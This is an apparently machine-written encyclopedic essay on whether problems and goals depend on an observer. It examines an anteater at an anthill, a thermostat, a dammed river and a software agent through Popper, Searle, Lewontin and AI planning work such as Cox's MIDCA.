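# Do problems and goals exist independently of an observer?

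## What do "problem", "goal" and "observer" mean in this debate?

Philosophers of mind and biology ask whether problems and goals exist independently of an observer. The question also comes up in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and in the theory of artificial agents. People say that a seedling is trying to reach the light, or that a chess program is trying to capture the queen. Such sentences may describe something about the seedling and the program, or they may only be a convenient way to talk.

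Suppose an anteater comes to an anthill at the end of a dry season, when the sun has baked the earth around the ants into a hard wall. The anteater has not eaten since the day before. It pushes its snout against the wall, flicks out its tongue and gets no ants. No person is within fifty kilometres. One side of the debate holds that the anteater has a problem whether or not anyone describes it, because a problem is an obstacle to an aim, and both the obstacle and the aim are there. The other side holds that the grassland contains an animal, some ants and a wall, and that an intelligent observer supplies the descriptions "problem" and "goal".

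The two sides agree about the wall and what the animal does, but disagree about whether anything else is true of the scene. Describing the scene is hard without words like "tries" or "hungry", which one side takes as plain reporting and the other as interpretation.

A goal, or aim, is a state of affairs towards which people say a system is directed, whether or not they are right. A problem is a situation in which something stands between a system and its goal. The bearer is the creature or system that supposedly has the goal or problem, and an observer is someone else who describes the bearer and its situation. Whether problems and goals exist independently of an observer may have more possible answers than yes and no. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether biologists' talk of goals is objective fact, anthropomorphic bias (the habit of seeing human traits in things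 that lack them) or a valuable heuristic, which can be useful without being literally true.

### A start, a goal and some actions

Psychologists who study problem solving usually describe a problem by a starting state, a goal state and the actions that lead from one state to another. Öllinger and Goel (2010) work through a standard example, the Tower of Hanoi, in *Problem Solving*. Three disks of different sizes sit on the leftmost of three pegs, and the player must move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order on each peg, so there are 3³ = 27 possible states. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

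In symbols, a problem consists of a set of states S, a starting state s₀ in S, a set of actions A, each of which turns some states into others, and a set of goal states G within S. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in G.

The anteater's case fits this form. Let a state record how many layers of wall remain and whether the animal has ants in its mouth. Suppose s₀ is "three layers, no ants", and G contains every state with ants in the mouth. The actions are to claw, which removes one layer, and to lick, which brings in ants if no wall remains and otherwise changes nothing. The shortest solution is then claw, claw, claw, lick. The wall is an obstacle in an exact sense, because licking does not reach the goal from s₀ but would if the wall were gone. An animal without claws would have no solution. If G is instead "wall still whole", as it roughly is for the ants,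 the wall obstructs nothing and the anteater causes the trouble.

The disagreement is about G, the goal, since the claws, the earth and the effect of one on the other are matters of physics. In the laboratory, an experimenter explains the puzzle and the player goes along with it, so nobody wonders where the goal came from, but nobody gave the anteater instructions. One could write down a different G for the same scene, such as "claws worn short", and calculate a solution to that just as easily. The formal definition needs some G and works the same whatever its source, so it can't be used to determine whether the anteater really has the goal of eating ants.

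Wolfgang Köhler's work with chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1914 and 1917 is a case somewhere between the puzzle and the anthill. Öllinger and Goel describe how Köhler put a banana out of reach of an ape named Sultan and left two sticks in the compound. After a few minutes, Sultan joined the sticks and pulled the banana in. Köhler arranged the obstacle, but he did not have to tell Sultan to want the banana. A defender of the observer view can still answer that the fruit counted as a goal, and the sticks as a means, under a description that Köhler supplied.

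Some definitions of "problem" are broader than others. *Problem Solving*, an online textbook chapter with the same title as Öllinger and Goel's, starts with the broadest, which counts any situation that differs from a desired goal as a problem. It recommends this definition for discussing evolutionary adaptation. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) extend the framework of states and search, which developed around symbolic puzzles, to living systems at many scales.

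Öllinger and Goel use a narrower definition, under which someone has a problem only if they know no ready-made way across the gap. Multiplying 3 by 4 is not a problem for most adults, who recall the answer, but it is for a seven-year-old who is learning to multiply. By that standard, an old anteater that has opened hundreds of anthills may have no problem at the next one, unless its usual method fails on the wall. That would be a good reason to deny that the anteater has a problem, but it has nothing to do with observers. The broader definition, which requires only that something stand in the way, avoids this side issue.

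Öllinger and Goel add that a two-year-old cannot recognise 3 × 4 as a problem. But a person can have a problem without recognising it, like a driver who has not yet noticed a slow puncture. The two-year-old probably does not have a problem, because a child who does not understand the question has no goal of answering it.

### Three claims about dependence

"Problems depend on an observer" can mean at least three things, and someone who defends one of them can easily end up believing another.

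The boldest is the **outside-observer claim**, which holds that a situation is a problem only if someone other than the bearer describes it, or would treat it, as one. If that is right, the anteater alone on the grassland has no problem. *Do bacteria think*, a post on the blog *Evolving Thoughts*, comes close to this position. It denies that functions (what parts are for, as the heart is for pumping blood) exist outside our characterisations of living systems, and that natural selection involves any problem solving. Its reason is that biologists should not use categories made for human beings unless they have to. That is a reasonable rule about vocabulary, but it does not imply the outside-observer claim, because the anteater could have a problem even if biologists stopped using the word.

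The **some-mind claim** is weaker. It says that problems exist only where some mind wants something, and that this mind can belong to whatever has the problem. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, writes that "a goal is a mentalistic object" and that electrons have no goals and solve no problems. He says that people who imagine a goal imagine an agent that wants things, and he recommends thinking instead of a physical process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Someone can accept all of this about goals and still hold that the anteater has a problem without an outside observer. If the anteater wants ants, its own mind is enough to meet the claim's condition.

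The word "observer" is best kept for someone other than the bearer. If the anteater counted as its own observer, everyone who thinks it has a problem because it wants ants would hold the observer view, and the original disagreement would disappear only because the word had been redefined.

In *Human Problem Solving*, their survey of the theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell distinguish the solver's representation of a task, the "problem space", from the task itself, which the theorist defines "objectively (or from the viewpoint of an experimenter, if you prefer)". The parenthesis treats an objective definition and an experimenter's viewpoint as interchangeable, which is harmless for a psychologist running an experiment. It matters in this debate because the two may well be different, since what is objective should hold even without an experimenter.

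The **frame claim** is that a problem exists only relative to a frame, which is a set of choices about where the system ends, which variables count and which goals are allowed. Something has to settle these choices before anyone can say what the goal is or what stands in its way. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave a version of this claim for adaptation. In *Adaptation*, Lewontin (1978) objects to the common view among biologists that the external world sets problems and natural selection finds the solutions. He argues that a world without organisms can be divided into ways of life in infinitely many arbitrary ways. For example, no snakes eat grass, even though snakes live in it, and it would be odd to say that the world has been posing the problem of how to be a grass-eating snake.

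Lewontin argues that to call a body part a solution, a biologist must first decide how to divide the body and then say which problem each part solves. Biologists have explained the bony plates of *Stegosaurus* as solutions to the problems of defence, recognition in courtship and temperature control. They also tried for some time to explain the human chin as an adaptation, until they realised that the chin does not evolve as a unit. The lower jaw has two growth fields, one for the bone and one for the part that holds the teeth.

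But a frame need not come from an observer. Lewontin also points out that organisms determine, by what they do, which parts of the world matter to them. The phoebe, a small bird, makes dried grass matter by building a nest with it. An anteater's way of life might make the thickness of an anthill's wall matter and its colour irrelevant.

Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence have made similar points about tasks. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, in *Distributed Cognition, Coordination and Environment Design* (1999), credits Newell and Simon with the lesson that nobody can define an environment independently of what an agent sets out to do in it, and he wants to add social and cultural constraints. The lesson is broadly consistent with Simon and Newell's word "objectively", because once the task is fixed, nobody gets to choose which moves are possible. In the *Exercises*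 to a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth have students list everything on a desk and then find twenty things they missed, such as the ball at the tip of a pen. The students then discuss four statements, including that what exists in a world is a property of the observer, and that which individuals exist is a property of the task as well as of the world. The first of these is close to the outside-observer claim and the second is close to the frame claim, and a student could accept the second while rejecting the first.

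### Relational facts and observer-relative facts

A problem is always a problem for someone or something, which explains much of the appeal of the view that problems depend on an observer. A wall can be a problem for an anteater but not for a passing vulture. This makes the problem relational, meaning that it holds between two or more things, but it does not follow that an observer is involved. A fact is observer-relative, a term the philosopher John Searle made familiar, if it exists only because some observer describes, uses or values a thing in a certain way.

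Weight is relational. An astronaut weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, because weight depends on the body and on what is pulling it. Nobody has to own a set of scales. Poison is relational as well. An amount of chocolate that a person eats with pleasure can kill a dog, and it could do so before any vet had worked out why. ("Poison" does carry a whiff of evaluation, since it involves harm. One can replace it with "stops a dog's heart", and the relation is still there.)

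Velocity is the example most likely to mislead. A passenger asleep on a train moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track but is at rest relative to the seat. Physics textbooks often describe velocity as depending on the observer, but this "observer" is only a frame of reference, which need not contain anyone. The passenger's speed relative to the track is the same even if nobody on the train or beside it is awake, so a quantity can depend entirely on a frame of reference without depending on anyone's mind.

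Whether a piece of paper is money depends on what people do and think in a way that the dog's reaction to chocolate does not. A banknote buys bread because people accept it as money, and if everyone permanently stopped accepting it, it would be only printed paper. This does not make money a matter of individual opinion, since someone can be wrong about their own bank balance.

The word "for" in "a problem for the anteater" shows that problems are relational, which both sides can grant, but it doesn't show whether they depend on an observer. The two sides still need to settle whether an animal has a goal in the way a dog has a sensitivity to chocolate, or in the way a banknote has a value.

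### Four cases

Any answer for the anteater should also apply to other things that people describe in the same terms, and three of them are useful comparisons.

| Case | Starting state | Goal people would name | What stands in the way | Where the goal might come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anteater at the anthill | Wall whole, no ants eaten | Eating ants | The wall | Hunger, and the evolution of anteaters |
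| Thermostat in a cold room | Room at 15 °C, dial at 20 °C | Room at 20 °C | An open window | Whoever set the dial, and the manufacturer |
| River behind a dam | Water below the top of the dam | Reaching the sea | The dam | No evident source |
| Software agent with a task | Report written but not filed | Report in the shared folder | A missing permission | The user's instruction, and the agent's training |

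The thermostat is simple, but it has a sensor, a setting and a switch that responds to the difference between them, so something in the device corresponds to the gap between start and goal. It would keep switching the heater on even if the occupants moved out for good. A fair test of any theory is to ask whether it implies that the cold room would then be a problem for the thermostat, or that it had only ever been one for the occupants.

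The river has no such part. Water rises behind the dam until it spills over the top or leaks through a crack, and nothing in the water registers how far away the sea is. Most people would say that the river has no problem, and a theory on which it has one probably defines "problem" too broadly. In *Intelligence*, a short section of *The Society of Mind*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky remarks that plants and streams "don't seem very good at" solving the problems that people regard as needing intelligence. The river case depends on whether the river has a problem that it is bad at solving or has no problem at all.

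The software agent is a program, built on a language model, that can act on a computer by itself. Its user asks it to put a report in a shared folder, but it lacks permission to write there. It may try another route, ask for access or give up. Unlike the anteater, it received its goal in words from someone else.

We can see why that matters in a simpler machine described by Poole and Mackworth, a robot that steers towards a target location and runs into a wall shaped like a trap. One way out is to follow the wall until the robot has made as many right turns as left turns, and then head for the target again. So far the robot's situation is the same as the anteater's. In another of their exercises, someone moves the target while the robot is on its way, and the robot carries on to the place where the target used to be. It has reached the coordinates in its controller, but it has failed by the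 standard of the engineer, who wanted it to find the target.

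## Would the anteater have a problem if nobody were there to describe it?

The case for saying yes fits into four lines.

1. The anteater seeks ants.
2. The wall stands between the anteater and the ants.
3. A creature has a problem when something stands between it and what it seeks.
4. None of these statements mentions an observer.

So the anteater has a problem, whether or not anyone is there to describe it. This is the obstacle argument.

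Line 4 is true, but a statement can depend on people without mentioning them. "Today is Tuesday" doesn't mention anybody, yet there would be no Tuesdays if nobody had ever kept a calendar. A defender of the argument has to show that the other three lines would still be true on a grassland without observers.

The wall does stand in the way, since licking would work without it. But it is only one of many things keeping the ants out of the anteater's mouth. The tongue is too soft to drill, the ants live inside the mound and not on top of it, and it has not rained for months. People single out the wall because they notice it and an anteater can remove it, but all of these things would still keep the ants out if nobody mentioned any of them.

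Line 3 is a definition that readers can reject. Öllinger and Goel define "problem" more narrowly, and others may want to keep the word for questions that someone has put into words. The choice of definition makes little difference to the dispute, because the defender can say instead that the anteater has an obstructed aim, and the two sides would disagree just as much about whether it would have one without an observer.

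The remaining word to examine is "seeks". We can make the same argument about the river: the river seeks the sea, the dam stands between the river and the sea, and so the river has a problem. The dam holds back the water as surely as the wall holds back the tongue, and the definition has not changed. If the conclusion is wrong, as most people would say, the mistake must be in the claim that the river seeks the sea. The obstacle argument is therefore only as good as the reasons for thinking that the anteater, unlike the river, has an aim.

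There are some obvious reasons to think it would. When licking fails, the anteater claws. If the mound is too hard, it can walk to another one, and when it is full, it stops. It also has hunger, an internal state that builds up while it goes without food and that eating relieves. The water behind the dam has nothing like this, and that difference existed before there were any zoologists. But an opponent can accept all of this and still deny that the anteater has an aim. On that view, there are only hormones, nerve signals and muscles, and "it is after the ants" is a summary that an observer adds.

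If every observer vanished overnight, the anteater would go on clawing until it broke through, and then it would eat. This doesn't prove that its aim would survive, because a banknote in a drawer would also be physically unchanged, yet it would no longer be money. But the comparison leaves a difficulty for the observer view. The banknote would stop working as money because nobody would be left to accept it, whereas the anteater would still get its ants without anyone's cooperation, so it is hard to say what would have stopped in its case.

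### Popper's problems without a knower

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a lecture published in 1968, the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that there are problems nobody has ever noticed. He distinguished three "worlds". The first contains physical things, the second mental states, and the third the contents of thought, such as theories, arguments and problems. He held that the third is more than a way of talking about the second, and supported this with two thought experiments. In one, people lose all their machines and tools and everything they have learned about using them, but keep their libraries and the ability to learn from books. After much suffering, civilisation recovers. In the other, they lose the libraries too, and civilisation does not recover for many millennia. The survivors have lost the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference must come from what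 is in the books.

Popper argues that a book doesn't need a reader to contain knowledge, either. A computer might print tables of logarithms so long that nobody ever looks at most of the figures, yet each figure would still contain knowledge. He concedes only that somebody must in principle be able to decipher the book. This does little to support the observer view, since it requires only that a reader could exist.

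Popper viewed problems similarly. He thought people invented the sequence of whole numbers but not the prime numbers, which were an unintended consequence of it. The question whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes existed before anyone asked it.

This is a good argument that questions exist without anyone asking them, but the anteater's problem is not a question. A question that nobody wants to answer is not an obstacle to anyone. A mathematician who loses sleep over the primes has a problem in the sense of line 3 because she wants an answer and the primes present an obstacle to finding it.

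Popper has another example, closer to the anthill. Someone gave him a nesting box for his garden, and for years the birds did not seem to notice it. Then some blue tits inspected it carefully, began to build and very soon gave up. Popper says the box was part of an objective problem situation "in the context of the bird's world". He also says that whether the box was adequate is an objective question, even if someone takes it down before any bird has moved in. He thinks the same of every ecological niche, the set of conditions in which some kind of organism could live.

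It seems right that a hole is either wide enough for a blue tit or too narrow, whoever is looking. The same box might also be adequate for storing tennis balls, but it counts as a good or bad *nesting* box because blue tits nest in holes, much as dried grass matters to Lewontin's phoebe because phoebes build with it. The birds' nesting habits set the standard, so no observer has to. But Popper does not separate the box from the need for one. A box that no bird has noticed is an opportunity, while a blue tit in April with nowhere to lay its eggs has a problem, and would have had one even if nobody had ever put up the box.

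### Organisms that are aware of nothing

Popper thought that problems and their solutions follow the same course in science and in nature, which he wrote as

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂.

P₁ is a problem, TT is a tentative theory or trial solution, EE is the elimination of errors, and P₂ is the new problem the attempt creates. For the anteater, P₁ is the wall and clawing is the trial solution. If its claws slip off the hardest earth, that is an error, which the anteater can eliminate by trying a softer patch. Opening the mound creates P₂, because the soldier ants come out and bite.

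The scheme does not require anyone to understand what is going on. In *A Realist View of Logic, Physics, and History*, Popper (1966) applies it to a species whose first problem is to produce offspring. If the species succeeds so well that parents and young begin to suffocate each other, it has a new problem. The organisms may solve this by scattering their young or by sharing a common economy, which Popper suggests may be how single cells came to form larger bodies. In the 1968 lecture, Popper writes that "animals, and even plants, are problem-solvers", and that their organs and behaviour are trial solutions, like theories. Unlike an amoeba, which dies with its mistake, a scientist can give up a mistaken theory and survive.

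The blog post *Do bacteria think* denies that natural selection solves problems, and even readers who like Popper's three worlds may wonder which one contains a plant's problem. If plants have no minds, the problem is not a mental state. It is not in the third world either, because Popper's *Three Worlds* (1978) defines that world as the products of the human mind. In 1968 he had called the ecological niche only the "biological analogue" of a problem in the third world. So someone could accept all of Popper's claims about unread books while rejecting those about plants.

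*Three Worlds* contains a test that might help. Popper counts something as real if it can affect physical things, directly or indirectly, and he argues that theories pass because people have used them to change the world. A defender of the anteater's problem can say that it passes too, since the animal claws because licking did not work. An opponent can reply that the wall, the hunger and the nerves are enough to cause the clawing, without a "problem" as a further cause. But theories also affect the world only through brains and hands, so an opponent who relies on this reply may have to deny that theories are real too.

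### Does the biologist put the problem there afterwards?

Someone who holds the observer view could object that microbes don't report having problems. A biologist looks back at what happened, works out what would have counted as a difficulty, and adds it to the account.

Popper largely grants the point about the biologist in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, though not in the 1968 lecture. He says that anyone who claims that an organism tried to solve a problem P₁ is offering a "more or less risky historical conjecture". The conjecture is itself an attempt to solve a second problem, which he writes as P(P₁) and which belongs to the historian or the biologist. His example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who believed that he had solved one problem but, Popper thinks, had solved quite a different one. With animals and microbes, the scientist has even less to go on. Popper calls the claim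 that a microbe has solved the problem of penicillin by becoming resistant "a highly theoretical construction".

The microbe's problem isn't a construction merely because biologists have to conjecture what it is. Geologists date an eruption long after it happened, through a long chain of inference, but it happened whether or not anyone dated it. If a biologist's conjecture about P₁ can be wrong, there has to be something for it to be wrong about. The Kepler case shows that the bearer can be wrong too, so the problem is not simply whatever the bearer takes it to be.

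The weak point in Popper's argument is his account of what it means for a microbe to have a problem. He admits that such talk sounds metaphorical, and suggests that it may only mean that unless the population changed in a certain way, "it would get into trouble". If "trouble" means dying out, this is an ordinary prediction. We can make a similar one about an ice cube in a warm kitchen, which will melt unless somebody moves it, yet nobody thinks that the ice cube has a problem. If "trouble" means something more than ceasing to exist, Popper has to explain what is at stake for the microbe, which is again the question about aims.

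Popper's penicillin example also makes it hard to say who has the problem. The cells that penicillin kills do not become resistant. Resistant cells multiply in their place, and the population changes. So the solution belongs to a population that may never have sought anything, rather than to the cells that were in trouble. The anteater is a better example in this respect, because the same animal is hungry and does the clawing.

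Popper can exclude the ice cube. A practical problem arises, he says, when something goes wrong for an organism that has already adjusted to its surroundings, by forming an expectation or by evolving an organ. He concludes that problems and organic structures must have arisen together, and he sees no role for problems and solutions in the history of the stars or in the survival of stable chemical elements. His account also excludes the river, which has not adjusted to anything in this sense. The distinction is principled and does not require an observer, but it depends on the idea that an adjustment can go *wrong*. Whether natural selection alone can supply a standard for going wrong is a large, separate question.

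Some suspicion about the vocabulary is still reasonable. Nanay argues in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy* that Popper used Darwinian selection as a model for the growth of scientific knowledge until the 1960s, then reversed the comparison and used his conclusions about knowledge to say what selection is really like. Scientists have aims, so a word that fits them may imply aims when applied to plants. Anyone who defends that use should be able to say what the plant has instead.

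Boldachev (2014), in *Natural Selection or Problem Solving*, accuses Popper of contradicting himself. Popper promised a theory of knowledge without a knowing subject, but then compared how two subjects, an amoeba and Einstein, get rid of their errors. The charge would be more serious if Popper applied his scheme only to thinkers, but he also applies it to theories and plants.

 

Boldachev also describes selection as only a method of search, which varies something and tests the results against a criterion. Engineers who run such searches on computers know that the solution comes from the starting conditions and criterion they set. Explaining a result by "selection" without naming the criterion is like saying that liquids of different density lie in layers because the layers were selected. Nobody wrote a criterion for the anteater's grassland. Boldachev thinks that external conditions can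 provide one, but his analysis still leaves the defender to establish where the goal comes from.

Measurement does not settle this either. Chis-Ciure and Levin compare what it would cost to reach a target by wandering at random with what it costs an organism, and define search efficiency as

log₁₀(cost of random walk ÷ cost for the organism).

A score of 2 means the organism does a hundred times better than chance. On cautious assumptions, the models of amoebas following chemicals and flatworms regrowing their heads give scores from about 2.3 (two hundred times better than chance) to about 21 (10²¹ times better). But the calculation works for any target, just as the formal definition of a problem works for any goal. An amoeba that is good at reaching food would probably have a negative score if the target were "away from the food". Both that score and the one for reaching food could be correct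 with nobody watching, but neither would show which target was the amoeba's own.

### Twelve times over

Pangolins, aardvarks and echidnas live on ants and termites, as anteaters do. They also have long sticky tongues, strong claws and few teeth or none, although they are not close relatives of the anteaters or of each other. Vida, Calamari and Barden (2025), in *Post-K-Pg Rise in Ant and Termite Prevalence Underlies Convergent Dietary Specialization in Mammals*, collected records of the diets of 4,099 mammal species, placed the species on a dated family tree, and used statistics to infer the likely diets of their ancestors. They found that mammals had come to specialise in ants and termites at least twelve separate times since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

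The resemblance is useful evidence because these animals evolved it separately. If they had all inherited their tongues from one ant-eating ancestor, it would show little more than inheritance. When unrelated lineages evolve similar bodies, the most likely explanation is that they met similar conditions, in this case very small prey in very large numbers, often behind hard earth. Those conditions existed long before any biologist compared the skulls. This strongly supports line 2 of the obstacle argument, that the wall is really in the way.

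The count of twelve depends partly on how strict researchers decide a diet must be to qualify. A different rule might give a different total, but it wouldn't change the animals' anatomy, such as the pangolin's long tongue. The twelve are also origins of a diet, not of a complete body plan, and what counts as an obstacle depends on how an animal lives, even among animals that eat nearly the same food. The aardwolf, a termite-eating relative of the hyenas, licks up termites that have come out to forage and does little digging, so the wall of a mound matters much less to it than to an anteater.

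Convergence is much weaker evidence of aims. Rivers on different continents form similar bends when they cross flat plains because water and soft banks behave the same way everywhere, and nobody concludes that rivers want to bend. Similar results are evidence of similar constraints, whether or not anything was trying to achieve them. Convergence is even weaker evidence that a lineage was aiming at a long tongue, since the anteater's ancestors were at most trying to get their next meal.

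That meal may have mattered, however. In *Unended Quest*, Popper conjectures that preferences, or "aims" (the quotation marks are his), tend to change before bodies do. When a familiar food disappears, some animals try another. If it keeps them alive, selection favours first an inborn taste for it, then the skills to get it, and then the anatomy to match. If the anteaters evolved in this order, a liking for ants came before the long tongue and helped to produce it. A family tree of diets cannot show whether this happened, because it records only what animals probably ate, not whether appetite changed before anatomy. The opponent could redescribe the appetite, too, in terms of nerves and hormones.

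### What a planning program leaves out

Artificial intelligence researchers have faced a practical version of the same gap. In *The Problem with Problems*, Michael Cox (2020) objects to the standard definition of a problem, which fits the Tower of Hanoi and the anteater equally well. Cox says it omits what is wrong with the starting state and why reaching the goal would fix it, and that a person has to supply the problem, while the reason for calling the situation a problem "remains in the head of the researcher".

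Cox illustrates this with toy blocks. A program has three blocks on a table and the goal of getting block A onto block B. It picks up A and puts it on B, and its only reason to value the result is that someone asked for it. Suppose instead that the blocks are parts of a house, and the goal is to put a pyramid-shaped block on top to keep out the rain. The program might move in much the same way, but water in somebody's living room is a problem, whereas a random arrangement of blocks is not. Cox calls the first kind of task a puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi would also be a puzzle, since nothing bad happens if the player leaves the disks where they are.

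Cox proposes instead that a problem is a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions. More exactly, a situation is a problem for an agent when it puts the agent at significant risk of losing the ability to achieve its present or future goals, or to carry out particular actions. Because future goals count, Cox considers it a problem for a homeowner when uncut lawns and abandoned cars in the neighbourhood lower the value of the house, even if the owner doesn't want to sell now.

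On this account, the anteater clearly has a problem, because the wall makes licking useless and an animal that goes hungry for long enough will be too weak to do much else. The vulture overhead loses nothing. As in line 3, this requires goals but no observer. The clause about future goals may even make matters worse, because an agent might come to want almost anything, and almost any situation rules something out. Someone or something has to settle which possible goals count. This is easy for the house, because people often sell their houses.

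Cox also wants machines to find problems for themselves, and the formal version is meant for that purpose. It represents the current problem as

(s_c, s_e, B_k, H_c, χ, g′).

Here s_c is the state the agent observes, and s_e is the state it expected. B_k is its background knowledge, including what its actions do, and H_c is the history of its goals, plans and actions. The explanation, χ, causally links the present state to the loss of choice, and the new goal, g′, would solve the problem. In the version Cox sets as a challenge to the field, the agent starts with only the first four items and has to work out the explanation, the goal and a plan.

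The demonstration uses a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. Its program, MIDCA, is assigned to clear two areas along a shipping lane. On the way to the first area, it detects an unexpected mine. The mine is outside the lane, so the program classifies it as no problem for shipping and adds a goal of avoiding it. When it later detects another unexpected mine inside the lane, it adds a goal of clearing it. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues draw the same distinction between a harmless anomaly and an actual problem for an agent in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*.

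The two mines show that surprise is not enough to make something a problem. Both differ from what the program expected, and Cox writes out the first four items in the same way for each, so the explanation has to distinguish the problem from the mere surprise. They also show how easily the bearer of a problem can change without comment. The mine outside the lane is harmless to the ships, but it could presumably destroy the vehicle, so steering around it makes sense. By Cox's own definition, that mine looks like a problem for the vehicle, if the vehicle has goals to lose. The mine inside the lane is a problem for the ships and the people waiting for their cargo. Like the thermostat heating an empty house, the program would go on clearing the lane if the port closed for good and nobody updated the program.

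The software agent with the unfiled report is in a similar position. Without permission to write to the folder, it has fewer actions available, and its user may miss a deadline. Whether the agent also has a problem, or only the user does, depends on whether the instruction gave the agent a goal of its own.

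## Are goals and functions only assigned by minds?

Searle's test for whether a feature is observer-relative applies to cases like the software agent's. He asked whether a thing would still have the feature if there were no people to design, use or observe it. His example in *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997) is the Swiss Army knife in his pocket. It has a certain mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a knife only because people make, use and regard it as one. Searle calls features like mass intrinsic, or observer-independent.

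Observer-relative features need not be arbitrary, since not every object can serve as a knife. They also depend on observers' attitudes, which are not themselves observer-relative. If a woman treats a piece of sharpened steel as a knife, that is a fact about her even if nobody else knows it. Searle therefore counts minds, with their beliefs and desires, as intrinsic features of the world, along with mass and gravity.

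Searle sometimes explained intrinsic features as those that would remain if all observers and users ceased to exist. Hershfield (1998), in *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity*, objects that desires would not remain, although Searle counts them as intrinsic. Hershfield suspects that this is only a technical difficulty. One fix is to imagine removing everyone except the creature that has the feature. An anteater's hunger would still exist if there were no zoologists.

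*On the intentionality-relative features of the world* (Gouvea, 2016) reports that Searle replaced "observer-relative" with "intentionality-relative" in 2010 because the old term suggested an outsider looking on, like an anthropologist. In philosophy, intentionality means being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. So when Searle calls something observer-relative, he means that it depends on some mind, which need not belong to an outside observer.

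He also distinguished two senses of "subjective". A pain is subjective in the sense that it exists only while someone feels it. The judgement that Hippias is beautiful is subjective in another sense, because its truth depends on people's attitudes. Something can be subjective in one sense and objective in the other. According to *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003), Searle thinks that nothing would be a screwdriver without people, but that anyone can find out as a matter of fact whether an object is one. Similarly, the anteater's hunger exists only because an anteater feels it, yet a zoologist who says that the animal is hungry can be wrong. So even if goals exist only in minds, whether the anteater has one is not a matter of opinion.

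### What the word "function" adds to the heart

Searle's best-known biological example is the heart. His argument, which he gave most fully in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), has four steps.

1. The heart contracts and the blood moves. This is cause and effect, and Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, had already said that hearts pump blood intrinsically.
2. The moving blood keeps the animal alive, which is also cause and effect.
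3. The heart has other effects. It makes a thumping noise, and it exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the Moon.
4. People say that the function of the heart is to pump blood, and not to thump or to pull on the Moon. They also say that a heart that pumps badly is defective, while nobody minds if it is quiet.

The fourth step goes beyond the other three because it treats one of the heart's effects as the one the heart is supposed to have. Searle argues that nothing in the list of causes determines which effect that is. Biologists choose pumping because it helps the organism survive, and they take it for granted that survival is valuable.

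He supports this by imagining that people's values change while the heart stays the same. If people thought that the most important thing in the world was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and "the noisier heart would be the better heart". If they valued death above everything, a function of cancer would be to hasten it. Bolender summarizes the view in *Real Algorithms*: "The function of the heart is to pump blood" means that the heart causes the blood to be pumped and that this is good.

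Searle accepts that people discovered what the heart is for, but he thinks they could do so only because they had already accepted survival as the standard. Given that standard, how each organ contributed to survival was a matter of fact.

The thumping example shows that identifying an organ's function from a list of its effects requires some standard, but not that people have to provide it. According to Bolender, the philosopher Mark Bedau accepts that functions involve values but draws the opposite conclusion from Searle's. Bedau reasons that hearts do have functions, so there must be values in nature, and pumping is good for the animal whether or not anyone approves. Bolender argues instead that there are no values in nature, and therefore no functions, because modern science assumes a firm distinction between facts and values. Both arguments are valid, and the heart example can't settle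 which to accept, because that depends on whether something can be good for a creature when no mind values it.

### Hunger, maps and thirsty lawns

Searle treats goals differently from functions. He distinguishes three ways in which people say that something is about, or directed at, something else.

Hunger is directed at food by its own nature, so it has **intrinsic intentionality**. The English sentence "I am hungry" has **derived intentionality**. It really means something, but only because English speakers use those sounds that way. Maps and books also get their meaning from how people use them. When someone says that a lawn is thirsty, the lawn has only **as-if intentionality**, which Searle says is not intentionality at all. The speaker means that the lawn's situation is a bit like a thirsty animal's.

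Searle's categories divide up the four cases roughly as follows.

| Case | There without an outside observer | Real, but dependent on people | Only a figure of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anteater | Hunger, and trying to get at the ants | The function of its heart | None needed |
| Thermostat | The switching of the heater | The meaning of "20" on the dial, and what the device is for | "It wants the room warmer" |
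| River | The pressure of water on the dam | None | "It seeks the sea" |
| Software agent | Electrical changes in the hardware | The meaning of the instruction | "It wants to file the report" |

On this view, the cold room was a problem for the occupants, not for the thermostat. Hershfield notes that Searle had earlier explained talk about what a thermostat "believes" or "wants" as a convenient, indirect way to refer to the purposes of the people who design and install it.

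Searle thinks the anteater is different because it has a mind. His own example is his dog Ludwig, who was good at catching tennis balls that bounced off a wall. Many cognitive scientists would say that Ludwig's brain unconsciously calculates the ball's path from its speed, angle and elasticity. Searle complains that this mainly leaves out the fact that the dog is a conscious agent trying to do something. Ludwig also doesn't need words or symbols to want his dinner, because he just feels hungry.

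Behaviour alone does not prove that an anteater is hungry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* draws on Searle to point out that toy robot dogs and radios behave in some ways like people, though few would take this as proof that they are conscious. But Searle (2010), in *Animal Minds*, says that many species have consciousness and thought, and his *Minds, Brains, and Programs* treats intentionality in people and animals as a product of their brains' causal powers. An anteater's brain has much the same kinds of cells as a dog's or a person's, which makes hunger a reasonable inference. The evidence is weaker for the ants behind the wall, and an amoeba has no brain at all. Others reject the whole approach, including Dennett (1993), who calls Searle's view of consciousness highly idiosyncratic in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* and whose own theory draws no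 such sharp line between real and as-if goals.

For Searle, a real goal must also help cause the behaviour. When Sally drinks because she is thirsty, her thirst is part of the cause. An observer may be able to predict where a river will flow by saying that it seeks the sea, but no seeking makes it flow there. Two goals can even fit the same behaviour when only one of them helps cause it. Searle says that when he drives in Britain, he follows the rule of driving on the left. Because British cars have the steering wheel on the right, an observer could predict his driving just as well from the rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line", but he isn't following that rule.

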